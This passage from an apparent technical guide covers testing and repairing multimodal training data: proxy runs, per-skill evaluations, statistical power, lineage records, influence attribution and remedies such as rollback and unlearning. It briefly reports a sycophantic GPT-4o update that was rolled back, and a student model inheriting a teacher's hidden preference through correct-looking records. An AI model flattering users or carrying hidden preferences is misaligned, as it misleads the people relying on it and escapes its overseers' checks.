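Few teams can afford many full training runs, so they test training data on small "proxy" models. In *DataDecide*, the corpus that did better with a 150-million-parameter model also did better at one billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. With the same compute, a larger run stopped early predicted the better corpus as well as a completed smaller run. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at a single size.

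One prediction in five was therefore wrong, even though the comparisons were between whole corpora. A single batch usually changes a model less, so its effect is harder to judge correctly. It can help to measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Small models often answer hard questions at chance, so their accuracy barely moves, but this probability may be rising or falling. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the compute.

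The learning rate can reverse a verdict too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small text model on a web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original corpus won at one common learning rate, and the deduplicated one won at a slightly higher rate. Their explanation starts from the effect of one training step of size η on the test loss:

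```
change in test loss ≈ − η g_test·g_batch + (η²/2) g_batchᵀ H g_batch
```

Here g_test and g_batch are the gradients of the test loss and the batch's training loss, and H is the curvature of the test loss. The first term measures whether learning from the batch also lowers the test loss. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can outweigh the first and change how data recipes rank. At a very low rate, the first term dominates. Rankings of 23 data recipes from a 125-million-parameter model trained this way had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a tuned model eight times as large. Such a run hardly trains the model, so it would probably miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as a visual shortcut.

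Those experiments used text models. For models that take images, *HoneyBee* (2025) compared six sources of reasoning problems by training models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on each. Excluding three ties, the same source did better at both sizes in 10 of 12 pairs. But one source, ThinkLite-VL-Hard, tied for last at 3 billion parameters and came second at 8 billion. Single benchmarks were less reliable than the average across benchmarks. On MathVista, for example, MMK12 ranked second for the smaller model and last for the larger one.

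A data mix chosen with a small model can also improve a much larger one. The mix that Xie, Guo and colleagues found with short runs of the 4-billion-parameter model raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 61.5 to 62.7. However, they measured the effect of adding a single dataset only at the small scale. A small run is therefore a reasonable way to reject a batch that does obvious harm, but a close result needs to be repeated at or near full size.

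### Testing each channel separately

An overall average can hide a loss in one skill. *20/20 Vision Language Models* criticises the common practice of judging training data by a single benchmark average, and the survey *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* recommends checking visual, textual, temporal, numerical and action evidence after an update. The survey doesn't specify tests, but the following would cover those five types of evidence. The developer should run each test on the models trained with and without the batch.

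| What the answer should depend on | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Remove it, or swap in another record's image | Lost grounding on questions that general knowledge can answer |
| One visual fact | Change one object, colour or bar so that the right answer changes | Kinds of change that the test pairs don't include |
| Text and numbers on a page | Print unexpected values and require an exact match | Misreadings in layouts, fonts or scans outside the test |
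| The order of events | Reverse clips whose answer depends on direction, and require both answers to be right | Errors about duration, or clips where one frame gives the order away |
| The state of a screen | Carry out the action and have a program check the result | Side effects that the program doesn't check |
| Rare content | Score each rare category separately | Small losses, because few items are available |

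The image-removal test works only if the questions need the image. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models still answered ordinary questions correctly about 95% of the time when noise replaced the picture. A model could lose most of its grounding and still score almost as well on such questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image cut six open models' accuracy on the basic questions from 40–69% to 5–9%.

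*HumanVQA* (2026) falls between these cases. Models answer 57% to 94% of its questions correctly with the image and 49% to 60% without it. The paper also separately analyzes the questions that each model misses without the image, between 317 and 498 of the 960. A developer can do the same, but should test both updated models on the questions that the starting model misses without the image, so that both get the same test.

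Test results also depend on how the image is removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave four models the option of answering "unknown". None chose it when the image was missing, but two chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the image. Another test replaced the object named in the question with a different one, so "yes" was always wrong. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The study also found that changing the image can greatly weaken a model's support for the correct answer without changing the answer it gives, so the developer should record answer probabilities as well as accuracy.

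*CompoSET* (2026) provides 1,776 pairs of images that differ by a single labelled edit, in 16 categories such as quantity and spatial relations. All the pairs come from only 80 base scenes, so a model that has trouble with one scene may fail many related pairs. The set therefore contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Page and screen tests need similar care. If an invoice's printed total equals the sum of its items, the model can calculate the total without reading it, so the test should include invoices whose totals don't add up. If a screen test compares the model's click with a recorded one, it marks every other valid route as wrong. Running the action in a copy of the application avoids this, but it takes longer and the software itself can cause failures.

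### How small a loss the test can detect

Suppose a rare category has 200 test items and the model gets 70% right. The standard error of one score is 3.2 points. If the two models answer different sets of 200 items, the standard error of the difference is

```
√( 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200 ) ≈ 4.6 points
```

A true loss of 5 points would then reach the usual 5% significance level only about 19% of the time.

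As in choosing a checkpoint, testing both models on the same items reduces this error. Let b be the share of items that only the model without the batch gets right, and c the share that only the model with it gets right. The loss is b − c, with a standard error of

```
√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )
```

If b is 9% and c is 4%, the loss is still 5 points, but the standard error falls to 2.5.

| Design | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 5-point loss | Items needed for an 80% chance |
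|---|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 4.6 points | 19% | about 1,300 per model |
| Same items for both | 2.5 points | 51% | about 400 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that this gain from pairing requires no extra test items. Asking each question several times and averaging the results helps further, because a model's answers to the same question vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that, on a test of 164 items, the smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

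These calculations assume the items are independent. If the 200 questions come from 50 pages, four per page, a model that misreads a page may get all four wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same page, the paired standard error rises from 2.5 to 4 points. The analysis should therefore treat the page as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

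The same work compares a model with itself to check its method. If two sets of answers from one model differ "significantly" more often than they should, the error bars are wrong. It also uses equivalence tests, which require the developer to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the measured loss is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.5. The loss isn't significant, but the interval extends to a loss of about 6 points, so the batch hasn't passed.

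Testing many categories creates the opposite problem, false alarms. With 20 independent categories and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that pairwise ranking claims hold up only if the analysis accounts for both pairing and multiple comparisons. A standard correction for 20 tests would raise the smallest detectable loss in the paired example from about 5 points to 7.6. It is usually better to name a few important categories in advance and retest any other suspicious ones on new items.

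Even a precise paired test compares only two trained models, so the developer also needs the repeated runs to determine whether the batch or the seed caused the difference.

### Tracing the loss to particular records

When an update has done harm, the cheapest way to look for the cause is to search the records of where each sample came from. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* recommends tracking the seed, generator, verifier, transformations, repairs, training mixture and evaluations connected with each sample. For one chart question, such a lineage record might look like this:

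```
sample      chart 48213, question 2
seed        real chart 907, with source page and licence
generator   answer-writer v2, prompt 7
verifier    chart-judge v3, accepted, score 0.81
repairs     axis label corrected by script 12
used in     SFT run 14, steps 30,000 to 38,000
```

Suppose 36% of 89,000 accepted stacked bar charts have wrong answers, and the lineage records show that the answer-writing model changed halfway through. The developer checks 100 charts from each half and finds 12 wrong answers from the old version and 60 from the new one. This narrows the search from the whole dataset to the new version's records, which number about 44,500.

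The developer has to store the samples as well as the instructions for making them. Greco and colleagues point out that a hosted model can change while the dataset's configuration stays the same, so running that configuration again may not reproduce the data. Their framework can also keep the messages and tool calls used to generate each sample.

Lineage records show which update used a sample, but not what effect the sample had. Influence-based attribution estimates that effect from gradients:

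```
influence of record z on test case z* = − g*ᵀ C⁻¹ g_z
```

Here g_z and g* are the gradients of the loss on the training record and on the test case, and C approximates the curvature of the training loss. The result estimates how much the loss on the test case would change if the record had slightly more weight in training. To trace a wrong answer, the developer uses that answer as the target and looks for the records with the most negative values, because those records made the answer more likely.

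*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to two vision-language models with about 2 billion parameters. Its system, MOSAIC, divides each record's influence among learned features that correspond to phrases and image regions. It might show, for instance, that a training photograph affected an answer through the bottle in it rather than the table. Removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of one model's answers to visual questions, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%.

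That result shows that the features affect the answers, but not that the system found the right training records. When the team removed the image from the test case, the new ranking of training records correlated negatively with the original, at between −0.56 and −0.80. Attribution from the text alone would therefore be misleading. But an unrelated ranking would give a correlation near zero, so values this negative may partly reflect how the method scales gradients. The team acknowledges that influence only approximates the effect of retraining and leaves stronger checks against actual retraining to future work, so there is no accuracy figure for tracing a fault. The method also takes a lot of computation, since even the part of the model that the team analysed has about 600 million parameters.

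A related method in *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) measures each sample's influence on a set of test items for one capability, which suits a developer investigating a whole category of errors. Different methods can point to different records. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Attribution scores are best used to shortlist records. To test the shortlist, the developer can retrain once without the 1,000 highest-ranked records and once without 1,000 random records from the same source. If only the first run removes the fault, the ranking was useful.

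### Testing whether a model trained on a generator's output

Sometimes another company holds the lineage records. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainProVe, a test of whether a suspect image classifier was trained on pictures from a particular generator. The tester uses the generator to make two sets of pictures, trains a new "shadow" classifier on one, and compares both classifiers on the other. If the suspect's accuracy isn't unusually low compared with the shadow's, the tester concludes that the suspect was trained on that generator's pictures.

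The test was right 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on CIFAR-100, two sets of small images. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on ImageNet-100, whose images are larger and more varied. Only one in five of the suspect models had trained on the generator's output, so always answering "no" would have scored 80%. One ImageNet-100 test took 35.1 hours on a single consumer graphics card, nearly all of it spent generating images.

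The test is also hard to apply to MLLMs, because a strong model trained only on real images might do well on the generator's pictures and be wrongly flagged. For a team's own data, lineage records show more reliably, and with almost no effort, whether a model was trained on the generator's output.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on when the fault entered and how precisely the developer can identify the bad data.

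| Remedy | What it removes | What can survive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned since then | Faults that were already present | All useful later training |
| Retrain without the batch | The batch's effect on the new model | Similar bad records that the search missed | Repeating the run from the last clean checkpoint |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Bad behaviour in situations the new data cover | The same behaviour elsewhere | A short run and good new data |
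| Unlearning | The answers or content it targets | Traces that reappear under other conditions | A short run and extensive testing |

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the fastest way to protect users. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after a sycophantic update. But the checkpoint must predate the fault. Xie and Hu say model collapse is generally considered irreversible. That is plausible if a team has only the collapsed model and its output, but a team that kept an early checkpoint and its human-origin data can start again from those.

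In Gou and colleagues' experiment with deliberately false answers, switching off a few of the damaged model's parameters raised its score by roughly 90% as much as retraining on only the correct records. The researchers knew exactly which records were false, so a developer who has to guess would probably get a smaller improvement.

Corrective fine-tuning can require a lot of new data. In the earlier kitchen example, 50 of the 80 captions for kitchens with a microwave falsely mentioned a refrigerator. If the developer keeps them and trains on the old and new captions together, adding 21 correct captions puts the false ones in the minority, but reducing their share to 5% takes 920. Deleting the 50 false captions and retraining removes the problem without new data. Fine-tuning on correct captions after the original training gives them more weight, so it may need fewer of them, but the error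 can remain for kitchens unlike those in the new data. Fifty steps of late correction also did little to remove a video model's shortcut.

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain data, often by training it to make particular answers less likely. This can suppress knowledge without removing it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, text models still retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Compressing the models to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make them cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%. The developer should therefore test the version users will get, including any compression.

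Neither targeted repair works well for a fault that nobody can describe. A model can pick up a hidden preference from its teacher through records that all look correct, so retraining without any of that teacher's data is safer. A clean result from a contamination detector does not show that a repair worked, because further training can hide the signs of a leak.

The best standard for judging a repair is the model trained without the batch. If that model scores 70% on stacked bar charts, the faulty one 65% and the repaired one 69%, the repair has recovered four of the five points lost on those questions. The developer should then compare the repaired model with the one trained without the batch on new items and on the other channels, since a repair aimed at one test may do harm elsewhere.

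### Withdrawing what the faulty model produced

Replacing a faulty model doesn't correct the data it has already generated. If it wrote 500,000 captions for the next training set, a student model trained on them can learn the same fault even after the developer has restored the old checkpoint. The developer has to search the lineage records for every sample that the faulty model wrote, rewrote or labelled, and remove those samples from all planned training mixes. If another model has already trained on them, the developer has to trace and remove that model's output too.

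The developer should also review the decisions the faulty model made. If it served as a verifier, the developer needs to recheck the samples it accepted, and some of those it rejected may belong back in the dataset. If it supplied preferences or rewards, the models trained on them may also be faulty. If it judged checkpoints, the developer should repeat the comparison with another judge, which is possible only if the losing checkpoints still exist.
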